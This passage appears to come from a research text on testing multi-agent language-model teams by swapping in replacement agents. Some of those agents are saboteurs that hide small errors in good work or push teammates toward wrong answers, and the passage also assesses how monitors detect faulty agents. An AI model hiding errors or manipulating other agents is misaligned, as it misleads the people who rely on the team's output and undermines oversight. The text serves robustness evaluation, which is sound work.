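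Test agents are easier to make for language-model teams than for reinforcement learning. Phan's shared set took 40 training runs, whereas a language-model saboteur can start from a prompt. Fitting test agents into different teams is harder, because a hostile programmer doesn't fit in a team of debaters, and every team has its own tools and message formats. Instead of sharing the agents themselves, evaluators could share a fixed procedure that keeps the replaced agent's role description and either changes the model or adds a standard instruction to cause harm. AutoTransform already works roughly like this. The comparison would be a little less fair than Phan's, because the resulting agents would differ somewhat from team to team.

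A reasonable first set could contain these replacements:

- a newer version of the same model
- a model of similar ability from another company
- the same model with a reworded prompt
- an agent that stops responding
- an agent that gives random answers
- an agent that hides small errors in good work
- an agent that tries to talk the others into a wrong answer

For a team of four, replacing one agent at a time gives 28 cases. With 200 tasks per case, the test takes 5,600 runs, and the standard error of each success rate is at most 3.5 percentage points. Lee and colleagues put the cost of MA-Mesh at 17 cents. At that price per task, the whole test would cost about 950 dollars. The evaluator should use models with downloadable weights for the test agents, because a hosted model may change or disappear before the next team is tested. The evaluator should also set a fixed rule for whether each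 replacement starts afresh or receives the messages of the agent it replaces.

Teams with automatic repair need two scores, one with the repair switched off and one with it on. It is also more important to test these teams with cooperative newcomers, because a monitor that replaces every agent whose work looks unusual will do well against saboteurs but may also remove a good new model that phrases things differently. Lee and colleagues measure the share of faulty agents that a monitor finds, which false alarms don't lower. They note that Challenger-and-Inspector flags too many agents. An operator would discover this fault only by adding a competent but unfamiliar agent and checking whether the team keeps it.
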